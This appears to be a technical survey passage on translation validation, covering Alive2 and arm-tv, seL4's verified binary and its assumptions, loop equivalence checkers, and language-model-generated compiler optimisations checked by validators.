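Berger and colleagues used arm-tv to find the vector-insertion bug, in which the compiled code wrote a byte without checking that the index was between 0 and 15. The bug depends on both poison and memory.

| | Index 4 | Index 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Replaces byte 4 | Makes all 16 bytes poison and leaves other memory alone |
| Compiled code with the bug | Replaces byte 4 | Overwrites a byte outside the vector |
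| Repaired code | Replaces byte 4 | Replaces byte 4 |

At index 20, the faulty code changes a byte that the original leaves unchanged, so refinement fails when Alive2 compares memory. If an attacker could control the index, this might let them overwrite important data. The repaired code first applies a bitwise AND with 15, which keeps only the last four bits of the index. In binary, 20 is 10100 and 15 is 01111, so the result is 00100, or 4. Overwriting byte 4 is not useful when the index is 20, but refinement permits it because the original does not guarantee the value of any of the 16 bytes in that case. The mask does not change indices from 0 to 15.

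An ordinary test would probably miss this bug. The test would have to use an out-of-range index, and most people writing tests have no reason to choose one, since the resulting vector is meaningless anyway. Random programs from Csmith wouldn't help, because they avoid undefined operations. Berger and colleagues found a related bug in the instruction that reads one element of a vector. That bug is even harder to catch by testing, because a stray read doesn't change memory.

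### Results on 320,000 functions

Berger and colleagues ran arm-tv on functions from LLVM's tests and from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of benchmark programs. They allowed at most 10 minutes of processor time and 4 GB of memory per function.

| | LLVM's tests | SPEC CPU 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 232,981 | 87,738 |
| Timeouts | 3.1% | 40% |
| Main reason for unsupported functions | Vector arguments with no stable calling convention (55%) | Instructions that Alive2 lacks, mostly for exceptions (47%) |
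| Miscompilations | A small number | None |

The LLVM column overstates how well Alive2 does, because Berger and colleagues had already removed the functions it did not support. The SPEC functions are closer to what people compile. They tend to be larger and use pointers heavily, and they time out more often than LLVM's tests even at the same size. Alive2 found no miscompilations in SPEC, which is encouraging, but 40% of the functions timed out and others were unsupported, so the result doesn't show that LLVM compiled these programs correctly.

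Berger and colleagues found most of the bugs by combining arm-tv with *fuzzers*, programs that generate or alter code at random. Between April 2022 and July 2025 they reported 45 miscompilations, and LLVM's developers have fixed 39. Some were simple. For example, one function should have set one bit of its input and then kept only the bits in a certain mask, but the compiled version returned the input unchanged, so an input of 1 gave 1 instead of 0.

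In another case, LLVM's language and ARM's calling conventions had different rules for extending a one-bit argument to a full register, and no document specified which took priority. Two modes of LLVM's ARM backend handled the conflict differently. A proof could not settle which was right, so LLVM's developers discussed it and chose a rule. They then changed the mode that did not follow it, and arm-tv had to change too, because it had handled the conflict the same way as that mode.

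Berger and colleagues wrote more than 7,500 tests for arm-tv, but they still worry that it fails to check some of the conventions between functions, and they have no list of these conventions that they are sure is complete. They originally wanted a push-button tool for makers of safety-critical software who need to trust a new version of LLVM. They say arm-tv isn't yet such a tool, mainly because of large functions, concurrency and features such as interrupt handlers.

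### Small rewrites from language models

Function size matters much less when the validator only has to compare a few instructions at a time. Compilers contain thousands of rules, known as *peephole optimisations*, for replacing a short sequence of instructions with a more efficient one. Finding new rules takes some imagination, but Alive2 can often check them in seconds, so the task suits a language model paired with a validator.

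*LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted short instruction sequences from programs that LLVM had already optimised and asked a language model to improve them. The tool ran each suggestion through LLVM's optimiser, which catches syntax errors, and discarded any that were identical to the original or less efficient. Alive2 then checked the rest. If Alive2 found a counterexample, the tool sent it to the model, which got one more try.

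One rewrite that LPO found removes the first step from code that raises a number to at least 1, doubles it, and then raises the result to at least 16. That step changes the number only when it is 0, and both versions then return 16.

LPO was tested on 25 optimisations that people had recently reported as missing from LLVM. Between them, the six models tried found 22, whereas Souper, a conventional superoptimiser, found 15. The best model averaged 15.6 per round when given the validator's counterexamples and the optimiser's error messages, and 10.4 without them, so this feedback helped the model find optimisations as well as rejecting bad suggestions. Over eleven months LPO also found 62 new candidates. When the paper came out, LLVM's developers had fixed 13 of these, confirmed another 28 and declined three. One of the three would have blocked more valuable optimisations, a problem that Alive2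 cannot detect.

None of the patches that Xu and colleagues measured made the SPEC integer benchmarks significantly faster, so the benefit to users was small. But a run over 5,000 sequences cost only about $5.40 in model fees, and nobody had to read the wrong suggestions.

A rewrite for one particular sequence becomes much more useful when somebody turns it into a general rule. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, had a model do this as well. One of their examples is a rewrite with fixed constants, where ⊕ is exclusive or and & is bitwise "and":

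((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 becomes (x & 94) ⊕ 53

The general rule replaces ((x ⊕ A) & B) ⊕ C with (x & B) ⊕ D, where D = (A & B) ⊕ C. In the example, 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53, so D is 53. LPG produced general rules for 90 of 102 real optimisations. Of the 81 that involved only integers, it generalised 74, and Hydra, an earlier tool without a language model, generalised 35. Alive2 checked every rule, but it can't prove a rule for all word sizes at once, so LPG runs a separate check for each size up to 64 bits. When a check times out, LPG may reduce the word size until Alive2 can finish, and the proof then covers only the smaller sizes.

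The last step is to write the rule into the compiler in C++. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, tested three coding agents, running four models in all, on 19 real tasks of this kind from LLVM. They generated up to 1,000 test functions per task and used Alive2 to check what the patched compiler did to each one, excluding cases where Alive2 gave no answer. In these tests, the patches from the human developers and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no incorrect code. Gemini 3 Flash's patches produced incorrect code on 4 of the 19 tasks, GPT-5.4's on 5 and GPT-5.4 mini's on 7. Some of the incorrect code returned poison where the original code had a defined value.

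LLVM's usual tests rarely caught such errors, and they also rejected some correct code. In one task, the function added eight copies of a one-bit number. The sum is always even, so in one-bit arithmetic it is 0. An agent's patch reduced the function to "return 0", but the test rejected the patch because the expected text contained a longer calculation.

Passing all 1,000 checks doesn't prove that a patch is correct. Alive2 has compared particular functions before and after the rewrite, but the C++ code may also apply the rule to code unlike any of the test functions. To guarantee that a particular program was compiled correctly, someone must run the validator again while compiling that program. Alive2 includes a plug-in for LLVM's C and C++ compiler that does this.

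## Has a whole system been checked down to its machine code?

arm-tv timed out on 40% of the functions in a standard set of benchmark programs, so it can't yet give a complete proof for a large application. For one small but widely used system, researchers do have a proof that covers most of the machine code. The system is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. As a *microkernel*, it does as little as possible. It schedules threads, passes messages between programs, handles interrupts and controls which program may use which memory. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs on top of it.

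### From the specification to the C code

The proof starts from an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. Below that are a more detailed design and then the C code. The developers proved in Isabelle that each level refines the one above it. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they finished on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof. By 2013 there were more than 200,000 lines of proof for about 9,500 lines of C. Further proofs show that a program running on seL4 can't change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without authority.

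All of this is about a formal model of the C code, but the processor runs the machine code that gcc generates from the C. The guarantee could be lost if gcc had a bug, or if gcc and the model differed on the meaning of the C code. Such a difference is a real risk for a kernel, because kernel code deliberately breaks some of C's rules. For example, seL4 clears memory one word at a time, even if the memory will later hold objects of another type.

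Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, tried compiling seL4 with CompCert and found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's proof is in Rocq and seL4's is in Isabelle, whose logics are not directly compatible. The two projects also define C differently, and their formal definitions might disagree exactly where the kernel breaks C's rules. To connect them, the team would have needed a separate equivalence proof for seL4, much like the one they eventually did for the binary. CompCert would also have made the kernel slower, as Spinale (2025) notes in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*.

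So they kept an unmodified gcc 4.5.1 and proved that the binary it produced refines the C code. Their proof starts from the same model of C that the older proof ends with, so it doesn't matter whether gcc or the model follows the C standard, provided that they agree on this program. Nobody has to read the formal definition of C and judge whether it is right, as somebody must with CompCert.

### Two programs in one graph language

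The C code and the machine code look very different, so Sewell and colleagues translate both into a simple common language. A program in this language is a graph in which each node updates a variable, chooses between two paths or calls a function. A path ends at "Ret", a normal return, or "Err", an error.

The C version reaches Err if it breaks a rule of C, for instance by following a null pointer. The older, source-level proof had already shown that seL4 never breaks these rules, so the checker can assume that the C version never reaches Err. That proof rules out undefined behaviour, which translation validation alone does not.

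For the machine code, Sewell and colleagues use a *decompiler* that runs inside the proof assistant HOL4. It relies on a detailed formal model of ARM processors, which researchers had tested extensively against real chips. One of their examples is a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 for two unsigned 32-bit numbers. gcc turns it into three instructions, which add registers 0 and 1, shift the sum right by one bit and return. The decompiler extracts the formula

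result = (r1 + r0) >> 1

and proves that the instructions compute it.

The checker then pairs the C function with its compiled version. ARM's calling convention puts i in register 0, j in register 1 and the result in register 0. The question for the solver is whether any i and j satisfy

(i + j) / 2 ≠ (j + i) >> 1

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the two versions agree on all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. If i and j are both 2³¹, their sum wraps to 0, so both versions return 0 instead of the correct average, 2³¹. This check can't expose the mistake because both versions make it. In seL4, a mistake of that kind would have to be found in the proof of the C code against the abstract specification.

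As with arm-tv, the full query also covers memory and the registers that a function must preserve for its caller. If a function calls another, the checker treats the called function as a black box that is assumed to return equal results for equal inputs, and proves that assumption separately.

Loops need more work. If a C loop runs exactly four times, the solver can show that a fifth round is impossible, so the checker can treat the loop as a finite piece of code. For other loops, the checker needs a relation between the C code and the machine code that holds on every round. For example, a C function might search a tree for a key k by moving a pointer p left or right at each step. If the compiled version keeps p in register 3 and k in register 1, the relation is that whenever the machine code starts another round, the C code does too, with p equal to register 3, k equal to register 1 and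 identical memory. The checker proves this by induction.

An untrusted search program guesses these relations, and the checker uses the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR to confirm them. A bad guess wastes time but can't make a wrong binary pass. For 33 of seL4's 43 loops, the first plausible guess worked. The other ten took 15 attempts on average, and the worst took 84.

The search program and the checker were not fully separate. They shared some code, and the checker relied on the search program to copy the bodies of called functions correctly into their callers. In 2013, the step that turned the decompiler's formulas into graphs was also unproven.

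### Results at two optimisation levels

Sewell and colleagues ran the tool on seL4 as compiled at two of gcc's optimisation levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the tool proved every function that the earlier C proof had covered. Of the 26 functions it abandoned, 21 operate the hardware directly, three are start-up functions with nested loops, and two belong to an optional shortcut for common requests and contain hardware operations.

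At level 2, gcc copies many more hardware operations into ordinary functions, so the tool had to abandon 47 functions. Most of the 18 failures came from gcc restructuring a loop so heavily that the search found no matching points in the two versions. Level 2 was seL4's standard setting, and going down to level 1 makes the kernel 15 to 20% slower, depending on the request, so the proof still reduces speed even without CompCert.

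Having no failures at level 1 is remarkable next to arm-tv's 40% timeouts, but seL4 is an unusually easy target. Its developers write in a subset of C that forbids taking the address of a local variable, so the tool can treat the stack separately from the rest of memory. The previously verified code has no nested loops. Sewell and colleagues also changed the kernel when the tool got stuck. They widened some data types to remove unused gaps in structures, adjusted a function that looped over an array on the stack, and simplified another that had too many possible paths for the solvers to handle. Few programmers would rewrite working code to suit a validator. A language model might do it more readily, since it can produce another version with little effort.

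The team found no genuine bug in gcc, though seL4's developers had already worked around the ones they knew about. The team also found small mismatches between gcc and the model of C. For example, gcc may assume that a program never uses the same address for two incompatible types at once, and the older proof had not addressed this rule. The team added the rule to the model, and the old proof still worked almost unchanged.

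### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. About 340 lines of ARM assembly handle kernel entry, kernel exit and direct hardware access. About 1,200 more lines boot the kernel, and the proof applies only after they have put it into a consistent initial state. The developers review both parts by hand. They once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification, but the current proofs don't cover the boot code. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality proposes moving many of the boot code's decisions into a separate program, partly to separate verified from unverified code more cleanly.

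The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled and that the kernel manages it correctly, including the *caches*, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. In July 2026 this assumption turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that a program with enough authority could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The bug was in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors without virtualisation, including the verified ones. seL4 has its most complete set of proofs for this family of configurations. None of the proofs was wrong, because correct cache maintenance was one of their listed assumptions.

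Virtual memory is a subtler case because the kernel's own memory accesses go through the same address translation that it controls for other programs. The developers worked out by hand which conditions keep this from causing problems, then proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle can't check whether they missed a condition.

Some devices, such as network cards, can read and write memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so somebody must also verify their drivers to keep the guarantee. Many processors have hardware that restricts which memory devices can access, but the verified configurations of seL4 do not cover it.

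One program can sometimes learn another's secrets from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality proof also does not rule out every such timing channel, because the Foundation acknowledges that its hardware model does not capture them all. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are still working on a proof of protection against timing channels, according to Rob Sison's abstract for the September 2026 summit.

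Finally, users have to trust the proof tools. Isabelle and HOL4 each rely on a small proof kernel. Z3 and SONOLAR, which check the last step from C to machine code, offer less assurance, as the Foundation acknowledges.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defect in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. Version 17.0.0, the release after the one that fixed the cache bug, followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic reported a number of the problems. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with what the proofs don't cover.

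### Which versions have which proofs

Each proof applies to a specific configuration of seL4 on a specific kind of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification.

| Configuration | C matches specification | Security proofs | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
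| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality | Announced in 2021, but not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, since June 2026 | None listed | None listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Integrity, confidentiality (since August 2026) | None listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | None listed | None listed |

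In hypervisor mode, seL4 runs whole guest operating systems. The mixed-criticality version gives tasks budgets of processor time so that critical and less critical tasks can share a machine. The fast path is a shortcut for handling common requests. The seL4 Foundation lists binary correctness for only one board, the 32-bit Sabre Lite. No version that runs a single kernel across several processor cores has a complete proof.

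The status of the RISC-V proof is unclear. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), a post by microkerneldude on seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser's blog, announced the first such proof for any 64-bit processor. This proof was much harder than the 32-bit one because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the word size. Heiser and colleagues' July 2026 slides still show the RISC-V result, but the Foundation's list omits it. Perhaps the proof applies to the 2021 kernel and nobody has kept it up to date.

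Heiser wrote in a comment below the post that checking the binary for 64-bit Arm "wouldn't be too bad", but would be of little use until the C code had its own proof. Proofcraft finished that proof in 2024, but in March 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* had no item for checking binaries on any processor.

### A validator needs upkeep

One obstacle is the condition of the tool. Sewell and colleagues switched gcc versions a few times during their project, and each time had to adjust the part of the decompiler that works out how compiled code uses the stack. In a talk in September 2025, Spinale contrasted the tool's "former glory" with its current state. To restore it, developers would have to account for changes in gcc and seL4, both of which have changed a great deal since the project. He also wanted the tool to be easier to maintain, test and audit, and to handle 64-bit Arm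 and optimisation level 2.

Spinale's company, Colias Group, was rewriting the tool with money from the seL4 Foundation. At the time of the talk, the new checker was complete but the search for loop relations was not. By June 2026, the rewrite's documentation, *seL4 binary verification*, described a "handoff phase" in which the old and new tools could compare their intermediate results, down to the exact solver queries, to check that they behaved identically. The rewrite had evidently progressed since the talk, but matching the old tool does not by itself extend the proof to new processors or higher optimisation levels.

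An outdated validator should at least fail safely. If a new version of gcc uses the stack in an unfamiliar way, the validator can't find a proof and rejects the binary. Anyone who ships the binary anyway has to trust gcc. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 include a fix for a miscompilation by GCC 14.2 on RISC-V, which is a reason for caution. The miscompilation affected seL4_Yield, which a program calls to give up its turn on the processor.

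seL4 has already lost another guarantee through lack of maintenance. In 2011, researchers calculated an upper limit on the kernel's response time, which matters for systems such as brakes that must react in time. Their analysis depended on a tool called Chronos, whose developers stopped maintaining it, and by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the result. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V with a different tool. Its first estimate, about 21 million processor cycles, is rough because it uses placeholder figures for the hardware's speed. To tighten it, the researchers plan to prove limits on how many times the kernel's loops can run in C and use the translation-validation tools to carry those limits over to the machine code, so the new timing guarantee will also depend on somebody maintaining the validator.

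## What happens with loops, long functions and arbitrary word sizes?

The seL4 developers could simplify a function when their validator couldn't handle it. Most users of a validator can't do that, so they are left with the three limits that Liao and colleagues describe for automatic checkers like Alive2. Solver time can grow very quickly with the length of a function and the bit width of its numbers. The checker follows loops for only a fixed number of iterations. A proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones.

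### Hard formulas and many word sizes

For unsigned numbers, (x / y) \* y ≤ x is true whenever y is not 0, because the division rounds down. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. The solver works on a circuit of logic gates, in which the algebra that makes the claim obvious to a person is no longer visible. Schoolbook multiplication takes 64 one-bit products for two 8-bit numbers and 1,024 for two 32-bit numbers, plus long chains of additions to combine them. Alive2 also encodes both functions whole instead of splitting the comparison into smaller steps, so a longer function means a larger formula.

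Extra time helps only modestly. Liao and colleagues gave Alive2 two hours for each of 15 correct rewrites that it could not prove within ten seconds, and it proved five. Earlier, Lopes and colleagues raised the limit from one minute to five and gained less than 5% more results.

A rule can be right at one word size and wrong at the next. For example, a rule that replaces the sum of eight copies of x with 0 is right for 1-bit, 2-bit and 3-bit numbers, because the sum always wraps to 0, but wrong for 4-bit numbers, where x = 1 gives 8. Alive2 therefore has to check each size separately, and a rule that converts between two sizes needs a check for each pair of sizes. If one size must be smaller than the other and both can go up to 64 bits, there are 2,016 pairs.

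### An error in the fifth iteration

Suppose a program sums the first n elements of an array a, with i counting up from 0. A rewritten version reads element i & 3 instead of element i, so it uses only the last two bits of the index.

| Iteration | i | Original reads | New version reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a[0] | a[0] |
| 2 | 1 | a[1] | a[1] |
| 3 | 2 | a[2] | a[2] |
| 4 | 3 | a[3] | a[3] |
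| 5 | 4 | a[4] | a[0] |

A checker that *unrolls* loops to depth 4 replaces each loop with four copies of its body and ignores every input that would need a fifth. It therefore considers only n ≤ 4, where the two versions agree, and reports no error. At depth 5, the solver can return a counterexample such as n = 5 with a[0] = 1 and all other elements 0, where the original sum is 1 and the new one is 2.

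Formulas grow quickly with unrolling depth, and Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026) note in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation* that even depths below five can make them too large to solve. Nested loops are worse because their copies multiply. In one of the paper's examples, a bug appears in the third iteration of an inner loop, and unrolling both loops to depth 3 makes nine copies of the inner body. Jelvani and colleagues changed Alive2 so that each loop can have its own depth. Unrolling the outer loop to depth 1 and the inner loop to depth 3 exposes the bug with only three copies.

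The tool tries different combinations of depths. When a combination passes, the tool can skip all the smaller ones, and when one times out, it skips all the larger ones. This allowed deeper checks on the Test Suite for Vectorizing Compilers (TSVC), a standard collection of small loops, and occasionally on functions from SQLite, though later iterations still go unchecked. It didn't help with the compression programs bzip2 and gzip, mainly because the checks timed out at any depth.

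### One proof for any number of iterations

A proof by induction, like the ones for SIGNAL programs and seL4, covers every iteration of a loop. It needs matching points in the two programs and an invariant that holds at each pair of points. Each remaining proof step then involves only a short piece of code without loops.

For example, suppose a program adds 1 to each of n numbers in an array. Each number occupies four bytes, so number i is at address base + 4\*i. The source counts i up from 0 while i < n. The target has no counter and instead starts a pointer p at base, adds 1 to the number at p, moves p forward by 4, and stops when p reaches base + 4\*n. We assume that i and n are unsigned 32-bit numbers and that addresses have 64 bits.

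The natural points to pair are the tops of the two loops. The invariant is p = base + 4\*i, together with i ≤ n and the condition that both programs have the same memory contents. The solver has three things to confirm:

- **Start.** i is 0 and p is base, so p = base + 4\*i.
- **One more iteration.** Both programs add 1 to the number at the same address. Then i grows by 1 and p by 4, and base + 4\*i + 4 = base + 4\*(i + 1), so the invariant still holds.
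- **Stopping.** The source stops when i reaches n. The target stops when p = base + 4\*n, and by the invariant this also means i = n. (A 32-bit i is too small for 4\*i to wrap around in a 64-bit address.)

The proof needs the condition i ≤ n, which is easy to overlook. Without it, the solver would have to consider a state with i > n, in which the source stops and the target keeps running. The proof covers arrays of any length, so solver time doesn't grow with the number of elements.

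Finding the pairs and the invariant is especially hard for code from a search program, because no compiler has left a record of what it changed.

### From STOKE to data-driven checking

Early superoptimisers tried every short sequence of instructions, as Liao and colleagues recount in their paper on peephole optimisations. STOKE, the search program presented in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), searches at random instead, drawing on a large share of the nearly 400 types of instruction on 64-bit x86 processors. For Montgomery multiplication, a routine used in cryptography, it found an 11-instruction version that no series of short improvements could have reached from gcc's output. A checker therefore has to compare the original code directly with the final version, because it can't retrace a series of small rewrites between them.

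STOKE handled only code without loops. In *Data-driven equivalence checking*, Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to loops by running both programs and looking for patterns in the recorded values. In the array example, with base = 1000, the values would be i = 0, 1, 2 alongside p = 1000, 1004, 1008, which suggests p = base + 4\*i. The solver then has to prove this guess for all inputs, as in seL4's validator.

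Gupta, Rose and Bansal (2020) point out in *Counterexample-Guided Correlation Algorithm for Translation Validation* that this method paired the loops of the two programs one to one. It could not handle compiler *unrolling*, in which one iteration of the new loop does the work of several iterations of the old one.

In *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client*, Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017) still used a bounded check to guide the search for faster code, but they used a fully sound check to prove the result. Native Client was a system in Google's Chrome browser that isolated untrusted machine code. They made 13 of its string functions 25% faster on average and proved the new versions correct.

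### Two elements at a time

Many optimised loops use *vector instructions*, which process several numbers at once. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) compares a loop that flips the bits of one array element per iteration with a loop that flips two. If the array's length is odd, the second program handles the first element separately. When the second loop runs k times, the first loop may run either 2k or 2k + 1 times, so a checker can't assume a fixed ratio between them.

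Their checker guesses a relation between the programs, here p = base + 4\*i, and runs both on test inputs. It then pairs the moments at which the relation holds. For an array of five elements, it gets these pairs inside the loops:

| Elements finished | i in the simple program | p in the vectorised program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | base + 4 |
| 3 | 3 | base + 12 |
| 5 | 5 | base + 20 |

The vectorised program has no point that corresponds to i = 2 or i = 4. From this the checker infers that two simple iterations match one vectorised iteration, and the solver tries to prove that this pairing holds for arrays of every length. The solver must also show that no run can break the pairing, for example because one program stops while the other continues. The checker returns either "equivalent" or "unknown" and never proves that two programs differ.

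Churchill and colleagues tested the checker on 28 TSVC functions, each compiled by gcc and by Clang, LLVM's C compiler. It proved 55 of the 56 compiled versions correct and timed out on the other. For these proofs, they replaced floating-point numbers with integers and had the checker assume that different arrays never overlap. A typical proof took 45 processor-hours, which cost about $0.45 on cheap cloud machines. The hardest proof took 1,166 processor-hours and cost $11.66.

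Churchill and colleagues also proved the GNU C Library's handwritten strlen, which counts the characters in a string, equivalent to a version of a few lines. The proof took 3.3 minutes on one processor core. The handwritten version reads eight characters at a time, so it can read up to seven bytes past the end of the string. This is harmless on x86 processors because they grant access to memory in whole pages, usually of 4 KB, and the eight bytes always lie on one page. The checker does not model page permissions, so the researchers had to argue this part themselves.

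### Pairing without test runs

Gupta and colleagues object to the 2019 checker mainly because it can use a path through the code only if some test run took that path. One TSVC loop has three branches in its body. If a compiler merges eight iterations into one, the merged body has 3⁸ = 6,561 paths, and the tests would have to cover all of them.

An earlier checker by Dahiya and Bansal needed no tests. It tried to match paths by brute force and accepted a match only if it could prove that both programs take those paths under the same conditions, but it often timed out. Gupta and colleagues' tool, Counter, also builds the pairing step by step, but it discards some options and ranks the rest using the solver's counterexamples to failed guesses. The ranking matters because even one small pair of nested loops allows about 10¹⁴ pairings, which would take millions of years to try at one second each.

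Counter compares unoptimised LLVM code with the final x86 assembly. It proved 219 of 256 pairs equivalent, including all 54 that Gupta and colleagues built from 27 loop patterns, each at two degrees of unrolling.

Most of the failures involved optimisations that reorder an unlimited number of memory writes. For example, the compiler may change a program that fills a table row by row to fill it column by column. Partway through, the original program has filled some rows and the optimised one some columns. The larger the table, the more places their memories can differ, so no simple invariant relates them. The 2019 checker has the same weakness. Counter failed on 25 of the 88 functions compiled with Intel's compiler, which makes such changes most often, and on 4 of the 58 compiled with LLVM. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, still cite Counter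 as the state of the art for single-threaded integer programs.

### Vectorised loops from GPT-4

In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 TSVC loops to process eight numbers at once. They allowed up to 100 attempts per loop, tested the rewritten loops on random arrays and used Alive2 to check those that passed.

| Outcome | Loops |
|---|---|
| No attempt passed the tests | 24 |
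| Passed the tests, but Alive2 found a counterexample | 37 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 proved it within the bound | 57 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 gave no answer | 31 |

Alive2 showed that 37 of the 125 rewrites that had passed the tests were incorrect. In one of them, the original loop reads an element of array c only when the matching element of b is not positive. GPT-4's version always reads eight elements of c, which can cause undefined behaviour that a test run may not reveal.

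The 57 proofs are much weaker than those of Churchill and colleagues, because they cover only one round of the vectorised loop, which equals eight iterations of the original. One TSVC loop multiplies successive elements by 2, 4, 6 and so on. GPT-4's correct version starts with the eight even factors from 2 to 16 and adds 16 to each after every round. A version that added 2 instead would get the first eight elements right and the ninth wrong, and a one-round check would accept it. Random tests on longer arrays would catch this mistake, so they remain useful even after a bounded proof.

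Taneja and colleagues also assumed that the number of iterations is a multiple of eight and that arrays don't overlap. Overlap can make a reasonable rewrite wrong. If a loop sets a[i] to b[i] + 1, and b[1] is the same memory location as a[0], each iteration needs the result of the one before, so the program can't run eight iterations at once. *Conditionally correct superoptimization* (Sharma, 2015) argues that the best code for many applications is correct only under such conditions. Someone then has to make sure that every caller meets those conditions.

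A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but the one-round limit would remain because it comes from the checking method.

### Trivet: a language model fills the gaps in a proof

Liao and colleagues' tool for LLVM and Lean, called Trivet, addresses all three limits for a restricted set of programs. An ordinary program first writes the theorem and outlines its proof, splitting it into cases according to where undefined behaviour could arise. It proves the routine cases and leaves gaps for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fills the gaps, using Lean's error messages to correct failed attempts. In parallel, Trivet prompts the model for a counterexample, which Lean also checks. The theorem can be stated for every word size, so one proof can cover them all.

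One of the loops divides n by a, rounds down to get x, and counts how many times it can subtract b from x. The new version computes n / (a\*b) directly. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 5, x starts at 33 and falls to 28, 23, 18, 13, 8 and 3. That makes six subtractions, and 100 / 15 also rounds down to 6. GPT-5.5 supplied the invariant, in which q is the number of subtractions so far and all divisions round down:

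q + x / b = n / (a\*b)

This is 0 + 6 = 6 at the start, 1 + 5 = 6 after one subtraction, and 6 + 0 = 6 at the end. Churchill's and Gupta's checkers look mainly for simple linear relations between variables, and this invariant is not one of them.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations based on real LLVM cases. It proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. These 147 successes include 27 of the 28 cases with loops, 60 loop-free cases for arbitrary word sizes, and ten correct fixed-size cases on which Alive2 had timed out after two hours. Trivet proved (x / y) \* y ≤ x for 32-bit numbers in under six minutes. It is far slower than Alive2 on easy cases, taking a median of almost eight minutes for 15 proofs that Alive2 finished in under a second each.

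In the missed case, the original code uses a loop to add x to a total n times, and the replacement computes x\*n. If n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. GPT-5.5 failed to find this counterexample in five attempts. Trivet left the case undecided, which is the safe outcome.

With the outline, a proof cost $1.47 on average for loop-free code and $2.93 for code with a loop, and refutations cost $0.08 and $0.24 respectively. These averages cover cases that GPT-5.5 could also solve without the outline. Without it, the loop-free proofs cost $13.23 each, and the model completed only 47 of 60.

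Trivet supports only integer instructions, with no memory access or floating-point arithmetic. Code without loops must be a single block with no branches. If the original has a loop, its body must be a single block and the new version must have no loop. Trivet therefore can't prove the array example with p = base + 4\*i, which uses memory and has a loop in both versions.

### How large the programs are

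The longest optimised function that Churchill and colleagues proved correct has 149 lines of assembly, and the longest in Gupta and colleagues' results has 100. Dahiya and Bansal ran their checker on whole binaries, but Churchill and colleagues note that many function comparisons in a whole program are easy and involve no loop optimisations. The seL4 binary has 11,736 instructions, far more than any of these functions, but its validator also worked on one function at a time.

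Checking programs one function at a time requires both to be divided into functions in roughly the same way. Alive2 compares a function with its replacement, Churchill and colleagues' tool does not support function calls, and Counter requires the paired paths to make matching calls. A language model that merges three functions into one, or moves work from one function to another, can produce a correct program that none of these tools can match to the original. To use them, a developer would have to ask the model to keep the original function boundaries and give up any speed a larger reorganisation might have gained.

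## Can a GPU kernel written by a language model be proved equal to its reference?

The loop checkers in the previous section handle programs that run as a single thread. A GPU kernel runs as thousands of threads at once, and a mistake in coordinating them can make the result depend on which thread goes first. GPU kernels do most of the computing in machine learning, so companies spend heavily on making them faster, and language models now write many of the fast versions. Three research groups have recently built tools that try to prove this code correct.

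### Threads, barriers and data races

The threads of a GPU kernel work in *blocks* of up to about a thousand. Threads in the same block can exchange data through a small, fast *shared memory*, and each block usually computes its own part of the output. The hardware doesn't guarantee the order in which the threads of a block run, so the programmer has to insert *barriers*, where each thread waits until the others in its block have arrived.

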